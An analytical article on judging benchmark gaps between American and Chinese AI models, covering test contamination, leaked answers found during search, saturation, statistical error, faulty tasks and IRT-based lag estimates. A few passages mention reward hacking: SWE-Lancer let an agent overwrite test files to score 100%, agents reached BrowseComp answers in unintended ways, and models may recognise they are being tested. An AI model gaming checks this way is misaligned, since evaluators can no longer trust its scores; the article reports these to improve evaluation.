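Models can answer many BrowseComp questions without searching. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% with no tools when it had four attempts at each question. Five other Chinese models solved 20–26% of BrowseComp-Plus under the same conditions. On LiveBrowseComp, every model scored below 2% without tools.

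MiniMax's training data may have included BrowseComp answers, but the result doesn't prove it, because a model with extensive knowledge of films, football and universities can sometimes guess the answer from the clues.

### Why a model may do better on familiar tests

When test questions leak into training data, a model's score rises without the model getting better at anything else. Ihle and colleagues suspect that developers of open-weight models leave some test questions in their training data, train with the tests in mind, or both. According to Hindustan Times, Ihle thinks Chinese companies may "teach to the test" without meaning to.

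This can happen because tasks with checkable answers are convenient for both training and benchmarks. A model that practises thousands of such tasks gets good at new tasks of that type, but may remain weaker at open-ended work. Ihle and colleagues speculate that the gap is larger on real work than on private tests because the big companies with closed models have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

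GLM-5.2's success on the new office-work test counts against leaked answers as the whole explanation. It is still compatible with training on similar tasks.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, would produce a different pattern, with the student doing well where the teacher gave useful answers and badly where it refused. The Decoder uses this to explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude Fable 5's best answers. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced offensive cyber work, so those answers would have taught K3 little about such work.

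K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The British and American institutes switched off those models' safeguards for the test.

The cyber results are consistent with the accusation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into offensive cybersecurity. Refusals also can't explain why V4 Pro scored 16 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, since Claude does not refuse to translate programs between programming languages. Unlike leaked answers, distillation can give a model real abilities, so it is not a reason to discount a good score on new tasks.

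A developer could also write tests that suit its own model, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not come first on any of the company's own tests. OpenAI's screening of BrowseComp put its models of the time at a disadvantage, because it kept questions that they failed even if a rival model could already solve them.

### Whether outsiders can trust a private test

Private tests protect against leaks, but critics of CAISI's evaluation point out that outsiders can't check them. Only CAISI can run PortBench, so nobody else can look for faulty tasks, repeat the run or find out whether the harness suited one model better than another. CAISI reports that American models lead on the test, and it is part of the US government, which has an interest in that result.

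Other evidence makes it unlikely that CAISI invented the pattern. Ihle, who works for a Norwegian institute, used data from several organisations and found a larger gap on private tests. V4 Pro also trails Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, which is owned by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-government body.

CAISI scored the American models lower on that test than the foundation did. Opus 4.6 got 63% from CAISI and about 69% from the foundation, while GPT-5.5 got 79% from CAISI and 85% from the foundation. A reader pointed this out in the comments on Ihle and colleagues' post. CAISI calculates the score differently, which may explain the gap, but it did not exaggerate the American results.

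None of this confirms the PortBench scores. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of the benchmark. The agency could answer more of the criticism by letting a second institute run the test or publishing tasks it no longer needs.

### Answers that agents find during the test

A browsing agent can find leaked answers while it searches, even if its developer kept every test question out of the training data. People post benchmark questions and solutions on data-sharing sites, forums and study sites.

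*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include a link to a site that hosts the benchmark or similar exam questions. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source text, but not the answer. In the most serious, the page contains both the question and the answer.

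They tested this on six sets of medical questions, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, the agent read the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) and answered nearly all of those correctly. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another old set.

The effect on scores is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. But the agent read the answer to only three of those questions, which can account for at most two points of the increase. The rest would have to come from milder leaks or from differences in difficulty between the questions with and without leaks.

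For BrowseComp, Anthropic's corrections to the results of Claude Opus 4.6 give a more direct measurement. Anthropic describes its general method in the section on Humanity's Last Exam:

1. Block known sources of leaked answers in both the search tool and the page reader.
2. Have another model read every transcript and flag attempts that may have used a leaked answer.
3. Check the flagged transcripts by hand and mark confirmed cases as wrong.

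The earlier check missed three BrowseComp answers that Opus 4.6 had reached in an unintended way. An improved detector found them in March 2026, and Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

The detector flagged 11 answers from the team of agents. This time Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, and the team still solved eight. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Each correction removed three correct answers out of 1,266, or 0.24 percentage points.

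The rerun suggests that a model can often solve a question without the leaked answer, so marking every suspicious answer wrong may be too strict. But the single-agent correction covers only what the first check missed, so an evaluator who does no screening could have a larger error.

Leaks of this size have little effect on a comparison between models that score ten points apart. They matter more for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, whose best single-agent BrowseComp scores differ by 0.4 points, especially if the two developers screened their results differently. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes its results harder to interpret.

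A fixed document collection such as BrowseComp-Plus prevents leaks from the live web but makes the test less realistic. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the live web, and its planned release encodes the questions. Encoding makes crawlers less likely to collect the questions by accident, but it can't stop a developer who wants to train on them.

They also removed questions that didn't need a search. Seven models, four of them Chinese, tried 500 candidate questions without internet access. At least one model solved 121 of them, and the researchers dropped the 77 whose correct answers were least likely to be lucky guesses.

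### Scores near the maximum

Saturation makes different countries' models seem to converge. Suppose one country's best model always leaves half as many questions unsolved as another's. The two might score 70% and 40% on a hard test, a gap of 30 points, but 97% and 94% on an easy one, a gap of 3. If both countries' models improved over a year, an analyst following a single benchmark would see the gap nearly vanish, even though the better model still failed half as often.

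BrowseComp has reached this stage, with the best single agents from both countries scoring above 90% since July 2026. Some of the convergence is surely real, because Chinese models started so low in 2025. But the benchmark can no longer show whether one country has moved ahead again.

Scores on harder browsing tests still have room to rise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% on BrowseComp but solved 19% of the questions in HyperBrowseComp with OpenAI's own search and 27% with another search service. Aji and colleagues tested no Chinese models with search, so their results don't show how the countries compare.

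Faulty questions limit how much scores on BrowseComp can still rise. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that OpenAI removed questions with ambiguous or incorrect answers before release, cutting the set from 1,287 to 1,266. OpenAI's Deep Research agent never solved some of the questions in 64 attempts, but when given the answers, it found supporting evidence for most of them, so those were probably sound but very hard.

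*FineVerify* (2026) provides the best estimate of the errors that remain. It describes a program that checked 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions by splitting each into separate requirements and looking for evidence for each one. People then reviewed the suspicious questions and confirmed errors in ten of them, or 5% of the 200.

One question was written as if the author of an article and the winner of an architecture medal were the same person, but they only shared a name. Another required naming an e-sports player's former team, but the player had more than one.

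If the rate is the same in all of BrowseComp, about 63 of the 1,266 questions are faulty. The true number could be higher, since people had already checked the questions in BrowseComp-Plus and the program may have missed errors. It is still lower than 436, the number of questions Chen and colleagues left out of BrowseComp-Plus. They dropped most of those because the supporting evidence was hard to collect.

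An agent that scores 92.1% misses about 100 questions. Up to 63 of those may be faulty, which could leave only about 37 fair questions on which it could improve. A model can still earn a point on a faulty question by giving the expected answer, so a lead of a few questions at the top may depend on which model happened to match a wrong or incomplete answer key.

**Changing the tests over time** is one response to saturation. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. They ran most of the tests themselves. With each new era, the time open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model halved.

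That result and Ihle and colleagues' finding that the gap has grown since January 2025 could both be true. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models took to match only the first closed model of each era, while Ihle and colleagues also include the stronger models that followed. Open-weight models could catch up with the first agentic model quickly and still fall further behind its successors.

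The two groups also chose different tests. Cloutier and colleagues chose theirs by popularity and personal taste, and developers are most likely to train for well-known benchmarks.

### Chinese-language questions and access to the web

BrowseComp's questions are in English, which might favour American models. Zhou and colleagues wrote BrowseComp-ZH directly in Chinese because translated questions often turn into simple keyword searches or lead to sites with no Chinese equivalent. Its 289 questions cover 11 fields, including film, art, medicine and law.

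Ten writers with postgraduate degrees tried three sets of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised any question whose answer appeared on the first page of results. Other writers then had ten minutes to find each answer with a search engine, and the team discarded the 76 questions that these writers solved.

American systems led the first results in April 2025:

| System | Country | Web search | Score |
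|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | US | Yes | 42.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | US | No | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | No | 27.3% |
| Doubao, deep search (ByteDance) | China | Yes | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | No | 23.2% |
| Perplexity, research mode | US | Yes | 22.6% |
| Kimi, deep thinking | China | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek, deep thinking | China | Yes | 7.6% |

The quality of the search product mattered more than its home country. OpenAI Deep Research, Doubao and Perplexity searched repeatedly, while Kimi and DeepSeek's product each searched only once. DeepSeek-R1 did three times as well from memory as DeepSeek's product did with web search, perhaps because unreliable pages replaced correct answers the model would have given from memory.

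By 2026, language made little difference to the gap between the countries. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that American models led by an average of 6.9 points on the English BrowseComp and 5.6 on the Chinese BrowseComp-ZH. Seed 2.0 beat the best American model on both, but by less on the Chinese questions (1.0 points) than on the English ones (5.2). Every model in those tests used the same search service and page reader, so the results show how well the models handle Chinese but not how well each company's own product searches the Chinese web.

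Companies that test their own products do not all have access to the same websites. China blocks Google and Wikipedia, among other sites, so an agent running there may depend on a different search engine or a special connection. Much Chinese information is on platforms such as Baidu Baike and Zhihu, and Zhou and colleagues warn that search engines often index specialised Chinese content poorly. They do not measure how much either problem changes the scores.

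An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that missing pages can sharply lower scores. The paper removed every document that supported the correct answers from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left the search tool running. Six Chinese models averaged 26.1% with no search, but 6.2% with a search tool that could find only irrelevant or misleading pages. Blocking pages in a real evaluation removes only some of the useful ones, so its effect should be smaller, but it could still lead an agent away from an answer it would otherwise have guessed.

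On the live web, as on BrowseComp-Plus, changing the search engine can reverse a ranking. Aji and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and two Gemini models on 423 questions in 13 languages, first with each developer's own search and then with an independent service called Exa:

| Model | Developer's own search | Exa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.1% | 26.7% |

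Gemini 3.7 Flash is 12.5 points ahead of Sol in the first column and 4.5 points behind in the second. Google's search may have helped the Gemini models find videos, and 39% of the questions involve videos. Sol also used about 21 times as many tokens with Exa as with OpenAI's search, so the search engine may not explain all of Sol's gain.

These changes are much larger than the one or two points separating the leading BrowseComp scores, which each developer obtained with its own search set-up.

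## Deciding whether a difference is larger than chance

Two equally good models rarely get exactly the same score on a benchmark, because each has good and bad luck with individual questions. Before interpreting a small lead, an analyst has to check whether luck alone could have produced it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to do this with standard statistics, by treating the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions and working out how much the score would vary from one sample to another.

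### The standard error of a score and of a lead

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If a model has one attempt at each of n questions and passes a share p of them,

standard error of a score = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the difference between two models, A and B,

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Kimi K2 Thinking solved 60.2% of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp. The standard error of that score is √(0.602 × 0.398/1,266) = 0.0138, or about 1.4 percentage points. GPT-5 solved 54.9%, also with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points. K2 Thinking's lead of 5.3 points is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference.

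If two models are equally good, their measured scores will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference about 5% of the time, and analysts usually treat a difference larger than that as real. Adding 1.96 standard errors to the measured difference and subtracting them from it gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference.

| Comparison | Questions | Lead | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors | 95% interval |
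|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (60.2%) over GPT-5 (54.9%), BrowseComp | 1,266 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 to 9.1 |
| Kimi K3 (91.2%) over GPT-5.5 Pro (90.1%), BrowseComp | 1,266 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 to 3.4 |
| Invented scores of 60% and 55%, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 0.7 | −9.5 to 19.5 |

If two models were equally good, a gap as large as K2 Thinking's would appear less than 1% of the time. But K3's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be due to chance. So could the differences among all the single-agent BrowseComp scores since July 2026, because the highest (92.1%) and the lowest (90.4%) are only 1.5 standard errors apart.

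A five-point lead is much weaker evidence of a real difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks. A score of 60% has a standard error of 5.2 points there and 6.0 points on version 4.0, which has 66 tasks. If each model attempts each task once, two models scoring near 60% on version 2.0 would have to be about 14 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The formulas assume that the questions are independent draws from the pool and that scores are not too close to 0 or 100%. CAISI reports a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 for GPT-5.5 on the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME 2025 because the formula gives an uncertainty of zero for any perfect score. But a model that solves 95% of such problems would get a perfect score on about one in five sets of 30.

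OpenAI kept only BrowseComp questions that its own models had failed. The standard error of a BrowseComp score therefore estimates how much the score would vary across other sets of questions screened in the same way, not across web-browsing tasks in general.

### Why K2 Thinking's lead over GPT-5 is still in doubt

The standard error does not include differences in how developers ran their tests. Moonshot says in its launch post on the Kimi website that it copied rivals' scores from public sources where it could. K2 Thinking had up to 300 steps per question and 24,000 tokens of reasoning per step, and its harness hid old tool results when the context was full. The post does not give the limits behind GPT-5's BrowseComp score.

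Such differences could be larger than the lead. One of Wizwand's lists has GPT-5 at 61.5%, which would put it 1.3 points ahead of K2 Thinking. Moonshot did run its own test of GPT-5 on the Chinese-language BrowseComp-ZH, where GPT-5 scored 63.0% and K2 Thinking scored 62.3%. With only 289 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.7 points.

Changing a single setting can shift a score by more than chance would. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI had previously reported 64.7%, and the higher score came from using a new API setting.

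Increasing the benchmark to 10,000 questions would reduce the standard error of K2 Thinking's lead to 0.7 points, but it would not reduce any error from unequal test conditions. The 5.3-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from the test conditions as well as from the models.

### Comparing two models question by question

The simple formula for a difference treats the two models' results as unrelated. In practice both models usually answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for both lowers both scores without changing the gap. A paired comparison takes this into account. If A alone solves b of the n questions and B alone solves c of them, then

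lead = (b − c)/n

standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Questions that both models solve, or both miss, do not count toward b or c, so the standard error is smaller when the models agree more often.

Kimi K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp, missing about 111 questions, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1%, missing about 125. The published scores do not show how many questions both models missed, so the table covers three possibilities.

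| Both miss | Only K3 solves | Only GPT-5.5 Pro solves | Standard error, in points | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 114 | 100 | 1.16 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 35 | 21 | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 25 | 11 | 0.47 | 2.3 |

If the models share only 11 misses, the number expected by chance, the paired standard error is the same as the simple one. If they share 100, K3's lead exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, even though both headline scores are unchanged. A large overlap is plausible because some BrowseComp questions are probably faulty, and both models would tend to miss those.

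Miller recommends paired comparison wherever possible. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2025 paper by Wang found that paired comparison can be several times more powerful than comparing averages. But it requires both models' results on every question, and launch tables contain only totals, often copied from another developer. Developers could publish a numbered list of passes and failures without revealing the questions. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard does include data on individual attempts, which Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used for the audit in *Benchmarks as Software*.

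### Related questions and repeated attempts

Some benchmarks contain groups of related questions. The reading test DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. For Anthropic models on DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating every question as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as large, when allowing for the groups.

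Agentic benchmarks have groups too. All SWE-bench tasks come from 12 software projects, and an agent that struggles with one project's code may fail many of its tasks. The simple formula therefore probably makes SWE-bench scores look more precise than they are.

Repeated attempts at the same question reduce only part of the error. A score varies because of which questions are on the test and because of how each attempt happens to go. With K attempts per question,

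variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance between attempts/K)/n,

and the standard error is the square root of this. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between attempts is 1/6. A second attempt at every question cuts the total variance by a third, but even unlimited attempts cannot cut it by more than two-thirds.

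The official Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores average five attempts per task, according to *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026). In Miller's example, five attempts would lower the standard error of a 60% score from 5.2 points to about 3.5.

Treating five attempts at 89 tasks as 445 separate tasks would make the standard error much too small. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends a formula that treats repeated attempts this way. The paper reports running GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. The formula would give a 95% interval of ±1.5 points around GPT-5's score of 77.3%. The paper's results table gives ±8.5 points, which is consistent with calculating the interval from each question's average score, as Miller advises.

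CAISI may have made the same mistake in its mathematics results. It reports 95.5 ± 1.4% for GLM-5.2 on the 55 problems of PUMaC 2024. The formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points for 55 independent answers and 1.4 for 220, so CAISI seems to have run each problem four times and counted every answer separately. In that case, the true standard error is between 1.4 and 2.8 points.

For a fixed number of attempts, adding new questions reduces error more than repeating the same ones, because each new question reduces both the error from the choice of questions and the error from variation between attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 attempts when results vary much more between questions than between attempts at the same question. Trying 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying 10 questions 40 times each.

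Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time with a paired comparison, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, although its stated assumptions give 1/12. With the correct variance, the benchmark needs 727 questions.

Both figures are too low for agents, because the example assumes no randomness in the answers. If the variance between attempts is 1/6 for each model, as in Miller's other example, the test needs about 3,600 questions with one attempt at each, or about 1,300 with five. Scores near 90% vary less, but an unpaired comparison on BrowseComp with one attempt per question can still reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, and the leading scores are closer together than that.

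### How much agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest of these measurements, with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, with two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The standard deviation between runs, a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

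Setting randomness to zero did not make the runs identical, because small differences remain in how computers process the model's calculations. In one pair of such runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens about a fault in the web framework Django, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

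At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These counts are for repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, and adding more runs would not show whether a lead would hold on new tasks.

Run-to-run variation is already part of the standard error, so adding it again would count it twice. Devstral-2, for example, averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula for a single run gives a larger standard error, 2.2 points, because it also includes chance variation from the choice of tasks.

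Bjarnason and colleagues did not test any leading closed models or any harness with context management. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese financial exams, tests newer models but runs each only three times. In the harness Terminus-2, the standard deviation was 0.0 points for Claude Fable 5, 0.3 for GPT-6 Astra and 1.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first two scored above 96%, which leaves little room for variation. The older Kimi K2.6 varied by 4.5 points in Moonshot's own harness.

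Small variation between runs does not show that a ranking would hold in a different set-up, because every run uses the same one. K3.1 Pro scored 6.0 points higher than K3 in the Terminus-2 harness but 5.2 points lower in mini-SWE-agent.

A model's overall score can also stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary widely. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 on coding work. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but half of the 32 scenarios had mixed results. On one office-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

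For search agents, the share of variation that comes from repeated attempts differs by model. Mustahsan and colleagues found that it was about half for GPT-5 on FRAMES and about a quarter for GPT-4o, both with web search. GPT-5 was more accurate but less consistent, so repeated runs would be more useful for it.

### Average success and success in any attempt

Inconsistent agents gain the most when evaluators count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times.

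In the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3, each model had ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. K3 completed the attack once, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. The scoring rule matters here, because K3 would have tied with both if the evaluators had recorded only whether a model completed the attack at least once.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. If K3 and the model with six successes were equally reliable, results at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

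### Faulty tasks and graders

More attempts reduce the standard error but do not correct a faulty task. If the grader rejects a correct solution, the agent fails every time, and its score remains wrong.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such faults. Under the checklist, an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should pass an attempt only if the agent has solved the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with tasks in seven, problems with grading in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

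Some of the faults were large:

- In τ-bench's airline section, 38% of the tasks are impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing passes all of them, which gives it a higher score than an agent based on GPT-4o.
- In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving a task.
- In OSWorld, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

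A model used as a grader can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) notes that GPT-4o, the standard grader for the instruction-following test MultiChallenge, often scored answers incorrectly. OpenAI replaced it with o3-mini, and scores from the two graders are not directly comparable.

Faults in tasks matter more because they don't affect every model equally. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though people and language models had checked the tasks before release. In 16 of them, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one test required the agent to leave a database file completely unchanged, but the instructions did not mention this. Twelve tasks had broken because outside software or websites changed, and eight had problems such as too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one fault.

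The team repaired the tasks, released them as version 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. The order stayed similar, but scores changed by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose three places, while the two weakest agents lost points. In a separate test with much longer time limits, China's GLM-5.1 solved eight more tasks after the repairs and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed.

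### Many benchmarks, many rivals

If the gap between two equally good models would pass a threshold 5% of the time, that threshold works for one comparison but is too lenient for many. Moonshot's launch table for Kimi K3 compares it with five rivals on 35 benchmarks, which makes about 175 comparisons. If K3 and one rival were equally good on all 35 benchmarks and the results were independent, the chance of at least one gap passing the threshold would be 83%. If K3 were equally matched with all five rivals, about nine gaps would be expected to pass, and roughly half of those would favour K3.

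The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 35 benchmarks, this raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.2. K2 Thinking's difference of 2.7 standard errors on BrowseComp would be too small if someone had picked that benchmark as the best of 35 results.

Counting wins is another way to use the whole table. If two models are equally good, each row is like a coin toss:

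| Kimi K3 against | Wins | Losses | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 14 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 22 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 5 | Less than 0.01% |

K3's 19 wins over Sol are therefore no evidence that it is the better model overall. Its 30 wins over Opus 4.8 are far more than luck would produce, though they could reflect Moonshot's choice of benchmarks or test conditions. The true chances of getting results this lopsided by luck are higher than those in the table, because several rows test similar skills and five benchmarks appear twice.

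Comparing every pair of models adds tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the six models in Moonshot's table make 15. It suggests fitting one statistical model to all the results instead.

Reporting the best of several runs also inflates a score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing a run after seeing the results. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of five will be about 1.7 points above the average, and the best of ten about 2.3 points. The ten DeepSWE-preview runs averaged 34.4%, but one scored 37.0%.

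The same problem affects leaderboards that show only a model's best harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro has official scores of 60.8%, 74.2% and 78.7% in three harnesses. Most of that range probably reflects real differences between the harnesses, but a model submitted in many harnesses also has more chances of a lucky score.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the set-up on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another. For example, in its security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 known attacks and another to measure how often that attack worked.

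### What a table needs to report

Even a simple error estimate can help readers judge whether a difference is larger than chance. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, the model scored 41.7 ± 4.5% on PortBench, compared with 43.8 ± 5.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 60.7 ± 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. From these figures, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 works out to 3.2 standard errors, while the two Chinese models are too close to rank.

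To let readers judge a lead, a table should give at least:

- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks and any tasks left out. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it reported 74.9% for GPT-5. Counting them as failures would lower the score to about 71.5%;
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is the average or counts success in any attempt;
- the standard error, calculated from the average for each task and adjusted for groups of related tasks;
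- the standard error of the lead from a paired comparison, or the task-by-task results that readers need to calculate it;
- the harness, limits and grader for each model, and which scores the developer copied from elsewhere;
- the number of runs, set-ups and benchmarks the developer tried, including those it did not report.

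## Turning a score difference into months

Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.8 points on BrowseComp and lost to Claude Fable 5 by 4.7 points on Toolathlon-Verified. The sizes of these differences are hard to compare because a point is worth a different amount on each test, so analysts convert them into time. If the leading country passed the follower's score four months ago on one test and nine months ago on another, readers can compare the two results. Arguments about how much a country can slow down without falling behind also depend on time.

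The conversion depends on how fast the countries are improving, so an analyst has to measure that as well.

### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose the leading country's best model scored 50 on 1 January, 60 on 1 May and 70 on 1 September, a steady gain of 2.5 points a month. On 1 September the trailing country releases a model that scores 56.

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was at 56. At 2.5 points a month, the leader got there in the middle of March, so the lag is 5.6 months. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach 70. If the follower gains 2 points a month, it needs 7 months for the remaining 14 points. When progress is steady,

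backward-looking lag = gap in points / leader's past speed

forward-looking lag = gap in points / follower's future speed.

If the follower's rate of improvement rises to 3.5 points a month, the forward-looking lag falls to 4 months. The backward-looking lag on 1 September is still 5.6 months, because it depends only on what has already happened. As scaling01 points out, "the gap" usually means the backward-looking lag, since the forward-looking lag is a forecast.

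The forecast can be checked once a later model matches the earlier model's scores. DeepSeek R1, for example, took 4.3 months to match several of o1-preview's scores. On those tests, 4.3 months was the forward-looking lag when o1-preview came out, though nobody could know it yet, and the backward-looking lag when R1 came out.

### Three ways to date the match

The follower's model rarely scores exactly the same as one of the leader's models. In the example, its score of 56 falls between the leader's 50 and 60. An analyst can deal with this in several ways.

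**Nearest matching model.** Measuring from the leader's next higher-scoring model, released on 1 May, gives a lag of 4 months. This is too short, because the leader passed 56 before reaching 60. Measuring from its next lower-scoring model, released on 1 January, gives 8 months, which is too long. The analyst can report both as a range.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the next model up on Artificial Analysis' index. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and the 3.4 months would be the same if Fable 5 had scored 80. A lag measured this way says nothing about how good the leader's newest model is.

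**Interpolation.** The analyst can assume steady progress between the two neighbouring models and work out when the leader would have reached 56. This gives a lag of 5.6 months. The estimate is unbiased if progress was steady, but it depends heavily on two scores. If the May model's true score was 58 and it got 60 by luck, the lag should be 5.0 months.

**Trend lines.** The analyst can also fit one line through the leader's record-setting models and another through the follower's, then measure the gap between them in months. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both countries alike and shows whether the gap is growing. A lucky score also matters less when the line is fitted to many models. But a line smooths over sudden changes. If the follower has just made a real leap, its line will fall below its newest model and make the country look further behind than it is.

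### Item response theory, step by step

All of these methods need a single score for each model. If the models took different tests, a plain average of their results would favor those with easier tests. CAISI avoids this with an approach based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to compare students who sit different exams. CAISI treats the models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the exam questions.

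Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. If its ability is two units higher, it succeeds 88% of the time, and if it is two units lower, 12%.

A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that best fit the recorded passes and failures. Suppose model A solves 50% of a set of medium tasks and model B solves 88% of them. B's ability is then two units higher than A's. If B also solves 50% of a set of hard tasks, those must be two units harder than the medium ones. A should then solve about 12% of the hard tasks, even though it never attempted them.

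The shared medium tasks make this comparison possible. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Its later assessment of GLM-5.2 still uses older tests such as Cybench and MMLU Pro in the calculation, alongside newer ones. CAISI also uses the method to estimate missing results. It ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the full score of 32% from those.

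Without weights, a benchmark with 500 tasks would count far more than one with 30. CAISI therefore weights all subjects equally, and all benchmarks equally within each subject. Its evaluation of GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning, one of the five subjects it had used for V4 Pro, so the two overall scores do not measure quite the same thing.

### From 460 points to eight months

CAISI scales ability scores so that a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 Pro scores 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260 ± 28 (95% confidence intervals). The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)).

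| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
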